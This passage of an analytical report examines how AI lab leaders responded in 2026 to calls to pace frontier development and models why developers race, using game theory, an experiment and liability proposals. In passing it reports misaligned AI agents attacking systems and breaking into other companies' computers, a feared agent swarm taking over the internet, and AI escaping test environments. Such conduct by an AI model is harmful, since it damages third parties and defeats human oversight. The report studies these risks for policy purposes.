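Sam Altman's public position changed the most. Axios, which describes him as a leading proponent of faster AI, reports that he called the July attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He then said on a podcast that "we may have to pace" AI development. OpenAI's official statement on the employees' letter was more cautious. The company believed that the world might need to slow AI down "at some point in the future", as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui,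 2026) reports that by 11 September Altman was discussing a voluntary pause with rival laboratories at a staff meeting. A day later he agreed publicly that the companies needed to pace.

He was replying to an essay in which Amodei asked for three steps. Each company would let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

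Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been improving much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the July attack had shown what misaligned agents might do. He thought that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. Neither reason is a new estimate of the probability of catastrophe, which he had put at 25% a year earlier. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* had already urged governments to act faster in June, before the attack. His view of how to respond, and how soon, had changed. He wrote that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

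Other heads moved less:

- Demis Hassabis said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward", though the details needed work, and he linked it to Google DeepMind's own call for an industry standards body, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*. He had already supported a mutual pause in January.
- Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". He had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so this was not a new position. He also sells data-centre capacity to Anthropic, as IBTimes Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* points out.
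- Mark Zuckerberg suggested on 15 September that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, according to ETV Bharat. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns.

Zuckerberg presented Meta's delay as a reason not to coordinate. In his view, companies need no common limit if each can judge when its own model is unsafe. This argument holds only if the least worried company also judges its model well.

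Altman and Amodei disagreed about what to do next. Amodei thought companies might break competition law by agreeing to slow down, and wanted the government to help. Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for a legal exemption or new legislation before they began, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei too wanted companies to set voluntary standards while legislators worked, and insisted that no slowdown should let China overtake the United States.

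Governments were less receptive. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump refused to slow down, and China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. The essay proposing the plan was meant partly to encourage cooperation, but it gave at least one Chinese newspaper new grounds for distrust. The two governments' AI dialogue began a few days later.

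On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it provides for checks on the companies' safety work through internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, but does not address the speed of development. The companies that had endorsed slower development two weeks earlier therefore did not commit to it in the accord.

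### From October to December

Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices. In November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. This gave outsiders evidence they would not otherwise have had. But thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect trade secrets.

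On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He still called a full pause infeasible and undesirable. He wrote that Anthropic was voluntarily postponing the training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks and had paused the general release of new frontier models. It would also now wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help make later ones more capable, though safety research is exempt from this wait. He wanted Congress to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days.

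In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) called the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes there might be six more generations of models between the start of runaway self-improvement and dangerously capable AI. A rough calculation supports his complaint. If AI doubles the speed of research, a company that goes without it for 14 days loses seven days of progress. Over six generations, that adds up to six weeks. Even if AI multiplied the speed a hundredfold, the total loss would be less than 84 days.

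| Waiting period for each new model | Progress lost over six generations if AI doubles research speed | Most it could ever cost |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| 60 days | 6 months | 12 months |
| 90 days | 9 months | 18 months |

These figures are too high, because older models could keep helping during the wait. On the same assumptions, only the longer waits that Amodei wants from Congress could come close to the extra year or two he hoped for in September, and only if AI were doing nearly all the research.

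The six-week delay is a larger sacrifice in the short run. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called it "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But six weeks is only about 8% of the 18-month race in Gan's scenario.

Within hours of Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared standards of their own. These would limit how far AI may surpass people and require each company to show that its safeguards were sufficient before its models passed each successive level of capability. OpenAI announced no new pause, but it suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and published its own scores. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that outsiders can't verify these scores,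 that OpenAI's chief scientist admits that laboratories' scores are hard to compare, and that the proposal leaves open how the standards would be enforced.

By then, OpenAI's stated beliefs had changed considerably from its "at some point in the future" in July. It now declared that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future. That is a promise to limit its pace regardless of what its rivals do, much like the one Compton remembered making, but OpenAI did not specify what evidence would lead it to act on that promise.

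Developers kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and two more models on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches. Freedom Bunker, a partisan site, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. These releases came before Amodei's announcement on 30 November, so they weren't a response to it, and Google had presumably trained the models earlier. They suggest that the September agreement had not made Google slow its releases. If Google now delays its next large training run, outsiders may not find out for months.

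### Other reasons for slowing down

Companies may slow down for reasons that have little to do with catastrophe, such as having to fix their security. Hugging Face's attackers had used holes in OpenAI's own systems, and no sensible company would keep running the same agents on the same infrastructure. This explains the timing of both OpenAI pauses and why the first was so short. It explains Anthropic's November delay less well, since by Amodei's account no incident caused it, although the company did use the time to fix over 18,000 security problems.

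Legal exposure is another possible reason. OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies' computers, and Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation. A company in that position would want to show that it had acted responsibly, whatever it thought about superintelligence. Legal risk also gives outsiders some reason to believe what companies say. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, already disclosed a training delay of more than a month. False statements in a prospectus can bring lawsuits, so the delay is probably real, even though nobody outside the company saw the original schedule.

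Both disclosures also served as publicity. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei published his first essay when Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares. The second appeared eleven days after the shares began trading, and the price rose about 8% that morning. But funds that track a share index had to buy the shares the same day, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the essay. Altman's decision in September to rule out an OpenAI share sale that year is harder to explain as publicity. He called a sale "ill-advised" because of safety concerns.

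A leader also has a competitive reason to want everyone to slow down. In the game, a developer that is far enough ahead will match a rival's restraint even if it puts the risk at only 2%, so Anthropic could support pacing while worrying very little. OpenAI had a practical reason to slow down too. Siddiqui reports that Astra's popularity left OpenAI short of computing power in September, when it stopped accepting new customers for its $200-a-month subscription. A company gives up less by postponing a training run when it needs the computers for other work.

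Companies might offer just enough voluntary restraint to persuade legislators that strict rules are unnecessary. Or a leading company might be seeking regulatory capture, as Sacks said of Amodei's plan. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, makes the same charge, according to Freedom Bunker. OpenAI's November proposal doesn't ask for a law, which counts against the suspicion that the companies share a plan to capture the regulators.

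The best comparison would be with a company that slowed down after seeing what happened to others, without a breach to repair, an investigation to fear or a lead to protect. Meta's delay of Muse may come closest, but Zuckerberg described it as a response to concerns about Meta's own model. No incident prompted Anthropic's November delay, but Anthropic had suffered breaches earlier in the year and was in the lead.

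## Is reckless racing caused by misjudged risk, by harm that falls on others, or by a taste for risk?

When OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down in 2026, outsiders could not tell how much fear of catastrophe contributed. The reasons for racing are just as hard to identify. A developer may race because it underestimates the danger, because much of the harm would fall on other people, or because it likes taking risks. It may also understand the danger perfectly and race because it dreads losing. The cause matters because a remedy for one often does nothing about the others.

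### Why choices don't reveal reasons

In the two-developer game, a developer races against a pacing rival whenever

p(1 + D) < 0.375,

where p is its perceived risk and D is the harm it expects from a catastrophe. Anyone who sees it race learns only that the product is below 0.375. A developer that puts the risk at 2% and counts a harm of 4 races, but so does one that puts the risk at 15% and counts a harm of 1.4.

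The second developer may count so little harm because of a risk externality, which is the expected harm that a developer causes but does not bear or count. If a catastrophe does 4 units of harm and 2.6 of them fall on other people, a developer that considers only harm to itself counts 1.4.

A taste for risk has the same effect. Suppose a developer values a 50% chance of the prize as much as a guaranteed 56% of it. On a standard exponential model of risk-taking, it would then treat a catastrophe that costs it 4 as if it cost only 1.4.

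The gain from taking the prize from a rival can also be enough to cause reckless racing. This contest motive remains even if nobody misjudges the risk, and it is stronger when losing harms the developer. The table compares four developers whose rival paces, along with one that has none of these reasons to race.

| Developer | Perceived risk | Harm it counts | Cost of losing | Payoff from racing | Payoff from pacing |
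|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underestimates the danger | 2% | 4 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Ignores harm to others | 15% | 1.4 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Likes gambles | 15% | 4, felt as 1.4 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Fears defeat | 15% | 4 | 1.5 | −0.10 | −0.25 |
| None of these | 15% | 4 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Watching more choices would not settle the matter. As *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) explains, people may value the same outcome differently depending on how the world turns out. An observer who allows for this can rescale the values to explain the same choices with any belief that gives every possibility some chance. In the game, the developer that puts the risk at 2% would make the same choices as one that puts it at 15% but cares 13% as much about everything that happens if AI is dangerous and 15% more about everything that happens if it is safe. Their expected payoffs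 would be identical.

Observers therefore need other data, as *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) concludes. According to *Belief identification by proxy* (2023), someone who only wants to predict similar choices can use any belief that fits the observed ones, but someone studying motivated beliefs needs to know what a person really believes. A government also needs to know what a developer really believes if it wants to find out whether the developer needs better information.

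Perceiving more danger might even make people more reckless. Tan cites a model by Growiec and Prettner (2025) in which higher existential risk makes people more impatient, so they invest less in reducing that risk.

### Recklessness among developers who know the danger

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a contest in which each player decides how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but past some unknown point it destroys everyone. All the players know the probability that any given level of looseness is past that point, so none of them misjudges the risk.

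The danger depends only on the loosest restrictions any player adopts. A player that is more careful than a rival makes nobody safer and reduces its own chance of winning, so all players end up with equally loose restrictions. How loose depends on the player that most values winning relative to avoiding catastrophe. That player sets the pace even though all players have the same estimate of the risk, whereas in earlier examples the developer with the lowest estimate set it. A race led by one reckless developer is therefore not evidence that it has misjudged the danger.

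In Polborn's numerical example, the gain from winning is only a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe, and the risk rises steadily as restrictions loosen. The chance of catastrophe depends on how decisive a technological advantage is. If a player whose technology is 10% stronger than its only rival's wins 57% of the time, the chance of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is 6.7%. If the same advantage wins 95% of the time, the chance of catastrophe is 42%, and each player's expected payoff is −0.39, although each could have had 0.05 if both had kept to a safe level. If an advantage is decisive enough, the only equilibrium is for neither player to show any restraint, however small the prize.

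More competitors make this race safer, as long as the benefit of winning is no greater than the harm of a catastrophe. An extra rival makes a small advantage less likely to win the contest, while a catastrophe remains just as bad for the player that causes it. With five players, the risk is about 5% in the mild contest and 38% in the decisive one. Polborn's formula gives 32% for the decisive contest, but it accounts only for very small changes in a player's restrictions, and at 32% a player would gain by loosening them by about 3%.

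Fudenberg and Koh show in *Racing to Ruin* that well-informed firms can behave exactly like a firm that always wrongly believes its rival is about to stop. The mistaken firm judges the danger correctly but overestimates the profit from continuing, because it expects to pull ahead. If firms see at once when a rival stops, two rational firms may go as far as the mistaken firm but never further.

In one of their examples, a firm's progress increases both the value of the market and its own share of it. The rate of disaster starts at 0.2 per unit of time and is multiplied by e^0.4, or about 1.5, each unit. Their formulas give these results.

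| Who decides | Units of time until development stops | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| Two firms that choose the best common stopping date | 1.0 | 22% |
| One firm whose rival never leaves the starting point | 1.9 | 44% |
| The representative firm | 3.5 | 78% |
| Two rational firms, in the equilibrium Fudenberg and Koh plot | 3.5 | 78% |

In the last row, both firms stop after 3.5 units, and neither believes anything false. Each continues that far because, if it stopped earlier, its rival could go on and take a larger share of the market. An outsider who saw them stop there might still conclude that they had been overconfident.

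### How much of the race the contest explains

Gan tries to measure the contest motive and the risk externality in his model of three equal developers, each of which counts only its own loss from a catastrophe. He removes each force in turn and calculates how fast the developers would then go.

| What drives the developers | Computing power spent on making AI more capable | Chance of catastrophe |
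|---|---|---|
| Contest motive and risk externality | 50% | 75% |
| Risk externality alone | 0.33% | 12% |
| Contest motive alone | 3.1% | 33% |
| Neither | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing both the contest motive and the developer's neglect of harm to others lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. The contest motive accounts for 91% of this reduction if Gan removes it first, but only 39% if he removes it second, for an average of 65%. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of the harm will accept three times as much risk for the same gain, including a better chance of winning the prize.

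The result also depends on how dangerous racing is. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25% instead of 75%, the contest would explain 69% of the gap when removed first and 20% when removed second. The average would be 44%, so the risk externality would be the larger cause.

Neither set of figures is an estimate for the real industry. Gan makes the contest just strong enough to produce the speed he assumes for racing developers. Impatience and the risk externality explain little of that speed in his baseline, so he attributes the rest to the contest.

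Misjudged risk could explain the rest just as well. By Gan's formulas, even if the developers had no motive to outdo each other, for instance because a lottery awarded the prize, they would race equally fast if they thought the danger was an eleventh of its actual size. They would then put the chance of catastrophe at about 12% when it was really 75%. Such an estimate is plausible, since the median researcher in the AI Impacts survey gave 10%, though for a broader question.

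Gan and Polborn disagree about whether more competitors make a race worse. In Gan's model, two developers spend 11% of their computing power on capability research and face a 53% chance of catastrophe. Four developers spend 95%, the most they can, and face an 81% chance. In this version of the model, each developer's AI contributes equally to the danger, so a developer in a larger group takes into account a smaller share of the harm it causes. In Polborn's model, the most reckless developer faces the full danger it creates, however many rivals it has. The effect of adding developers therefore depends on whether the danger comes from all their systems or only from the most advanced one.

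### An experiment in which everyone knew the risk

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested how people behave when an experimenter tells them the risk. Between June 2024 and July 2025, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Their main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs.

Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The winner received 100 units, worth £2, but could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum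 risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Participants could see their current risk on the screen.

Participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10% and about 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered a prediction that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference.

They also measured each person's taste for risk before the race by having them choose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to a coin toss between 2 and 70. Those who chose riskier gambles were slightly less likely to choose Unsafe, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

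A player's choices seemed to depend more on the rival's choices. When the two were about level and the player had just chosen Safe, the odds of the player choosing Unsafe next were almost twice as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe. That analysis was unplanned. In the planned analysis, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others, the effect was less than half as large and just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The larger effect may have arisen because some pairs contained two reckless people.

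The effect in the paper's title is weaker still. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, the player who was behind was more likely to choose Unsafe, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe while their rival chose Safe, the estimate was in the opposite direction, with those ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

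At a maximum risk of 90%, selfish calculation can't easily explain the results. Two players would expect 59 units each if they always chose Safe, compared with about 7 if they always chose Unsafe. In the only equilibrium that Fernández Domingos and Han found at that risk, both players choose Safe throughout. Yet participants chose Unsafe more than half the time. They knew the danger, and their measured taste for risk did not predict this choice. Perhaps they misunderstood the strategy, or cared more about winning than about a couple of pounds.

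The experiment can't show whether harm to others causes reckless racing, because only a winner could suffer a setback. It is also weak evidence against a taste for risk among AI developers. One choice between small gambles is a rough measure, and people who found AI companies may like risk much more than people who answer online surveys. The same game could test the effect of harm to others by having a setback wipe out both players' earnings in one group, and the effect of misjudged risk by having another group estimate the risk themselves.

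### Tests that would tell the causes apart

A change that affects only one cause of racing should affect only the developers that race for that reason. The table shows how three such changes affect the four racing developers described earlier, again assuming that the rival paces.

| Change | Underestimates the danger | Ignores harm to others | Likes gambles | Fears defeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence convinces it that the risk is 15% | Paces | Races | Races | Races |
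| It must pay half the value of the prize if its AI causes a catastrophe | Races | Paces | Races | Races |
| A guarantee removes the cost of losing | Races | Races | Races | Paces |

The size of each change matters because a penalty as large as 14 times the prize would stop even the developer that underestimates the danger, and so would reveal little about why developers race.

Real evidence is also harder to interpret than the first row suggests. If a company keeps racing after a worrying test, it may not care about the result or may not believe it. To tell which, researchers would have to ask the company for its risk estimate before and after the test. If it accepted that the risk was higher and still raced, that would show that misjudgement was not its main reason.

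Researchers could use gambles unrelated to AI to detect a taste for risk, if they could measure it among the people who make AI developers' decisions. They would also need to know the rules of the contest, because Gan points out, citing earlier work with Stergios Skaperdas, that whether risk-taking people put in more or less effort depends on who is liable for losses.

Another test would compare companies' public risk estimates with their staff's private ones. If the private estimates are much higher, the company knows the danger and races anyway. If both are far below the estimates of independent assessors, the company may be misjudging the risk. Jacob Coxon has claimed that executives are more frightened in private than they admit, but nobody has published internal estimates that would confirm this.

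Paying staff for accurate forecasts is the usual way to get honest estimates, but nobody could collect a payment after human extinction. Researchers could instead ask about smaller events, such as whether an AI will break out of its test environment within a year. But someone whose shares would collapse after such an incident might bet on it as insurance, even while thinking it unlikely. *Belief identification by proxy* warns that ordinary choices can't reveal whether someone has this kind of stake in the outcome.

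Companies could also state the highest risk they would accept. Polborn quotes a history of the atomic bomb by Richard Rhodes, according to which Arthur Compton would have stopped if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. In the game, a developer with that limit and a racing rival would be treating a catastrophe as about 500,000 times as bad as winning is good, and one with a limit of 20% as five times as bad. Polborn calls the idea that anyone could calculate the probability so precisely "pure fantasy". But a limit can be informative even when the estimate is poor, because it shows how much a developer cares about the harm, though not whether a high limit comes from indifference to others, a taste for gambles or fear of defeat.

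Misjudged risk is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Amodei and Musk race despite their high estimates of the risk. If those estimates are sincere, better information about the size of the danger would not be enough to stop them.

### What happens when the remedy doesn't fit

The natural remedy for misjudged risk is information, and for harm to others it is liability. If competition itself causes the racing, developers need a rule that binds all of them or a smaller difference between winning and losing. A taste for gambles is harder to address because nobody can argue a developer out of it. A binding rule would still work, and a board or regulator with a different attitude to risk might also help.

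Gan's model shows how much it could matter to misdiagnose the cause of a race. The table gives two possible explanations for the same race, which has a 75% chance of catastrophe. In the middle column, developers know the danger and race for the prize, as Gan assumes. In the right-hand column, they have no contest motive and race because they think the danger is an eleventh of its actual size. The figures in that column follow from his formulas but are not his own results.

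| Remedy | Catastrophe if the contest drives the race | Catastrophe if misjudged risk drives the race |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| Correct the developers' estimates | 75% | 12% |
| Award the prize regardless of speed | 12% | 75% |
| Make each developer count all the harm its own research adds | 33% | 33% |
| A common limit set by people who know the danger | 6% | 6% |
| A common limit that the developers choose themselves | 6% | 33% |

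Correcting developers' beliefs helps only if they have misjudged the danger, and removing the prize helps only if they are racing for it. Making developers count the whole harm helps equally in both cases, because it triples the weight each gives the danger, whatever its estimate. A common limit does best, but only if the people who set it judge the danger correctly. Developers that all underestimate the danger would agree on a limit that is much too loose.

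Even a well-judged common limit would achieve much less if it could delay the most advanced AI by at most a year. In Gan's model, the best such limit would still leave a 47% chance of catastrophe.

### Can anyone pay for a catastrophe?

Liability is limited as a remedy because no court could collect damages after human extinction. Tan argues that it can still deter, because a developer can't tell before deployment whether a failure would be survivable. The prospect of paying damages for a survivable failure therefore discourages behaviour that could lead to either kind.

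The liability would have to be large. In Tan's model with two developers, the private penalty must reach twice the harm that each developer suffers, because a catastrophe harms both. In the earlier example, the harm to each developer is 20. A penalty of 40 would raise the value at which a developer deploys ahead of its rival from 1.25 to 11.25 times the cost of deploying. Deployment also becomes worthwhile for the two developers combined at that value.

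Few companies could pay such a penalty. One response is to penalize near misses, after which the company still exists and can be sued. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes larger punitive damages after a near miss, to reflect the catastrophe that might have happened, but scholars disagree about whether this would do more good than harm.

The effect of a fine for near misses would depend on how much risk the developer perceives. Suppose that near misses are twice as likely as catastrophes. The developer in the game that perceives a 15% risk but ignores harm to others would pace if the fine were 5% of the prize. The one that perceives a 2% risk expects almost never to pay, so it would pace only if the fine were about seven times the prize.

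Compulsory insurance could reduce this problem, because an insurer would charge according to its own estimate of the risk. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) argues that insurance encourages more accurate assessment of AI risks. If an insurer correctly put the risk of catastrophe at 15% and charged racing developers accordingly, a fine of about 92% of the prize would be enough to stop the optimist. But the insurer would have to know which developers were racing, and it has no past catastrophes to base its prices on. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers expect existing policies to cover most of the AI harms seen so far, but that catastrophic risks are different.

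The details of liability law can also bring the externality back. The same paper favours liability that is strict (the developer pays even if it was careful), limited (up to a maximum) and exclusive (nobody else pays) for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents. A limit makes the risk easier to insure, but a developer has no financial reason to consider harm above that limit. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes schemes that would spread the cost of a bankrupt company's catastrophe across the industry. Victims would be more likely to receive compensation, but each company would pay only part of the cost of its own failures.

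Liability in one country may also fail if a rival elsewhere is exempt. In the game, a penalty of a tenth of the prize is enough to make the developer that ignores harm to others pace if its rival also paces. If the rival races, the penalty has to exceed 2.4 times the prize, because a developer that paces alone gives up so much of its chance to win.

### Making the prize less decisive

If the contest drives the race, governments could reduce the advantage of winning. In Gan's model, cutting the prize from half of the industry's value to a quarter lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. Tan finds that sharing enough of the prize with the loser removes the range of values at which developers deploy at an expected loss.

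Gan also considers a remedy in which every developer immediately publishes all its capability findings. No developer can then get ahead, and each one's research advances everyone's AI, so each takes into account all the danger it adds. In his model, the developers slow to the pace they would choose together, with a 6% chance of catastrophe. In practice, developers publish late and leave out private research, and publishing would also help foreign rivals, which his model excludes. The remedy would help less if developers misjudged the danger, because they would still base their common pace on a mistaken estimate.
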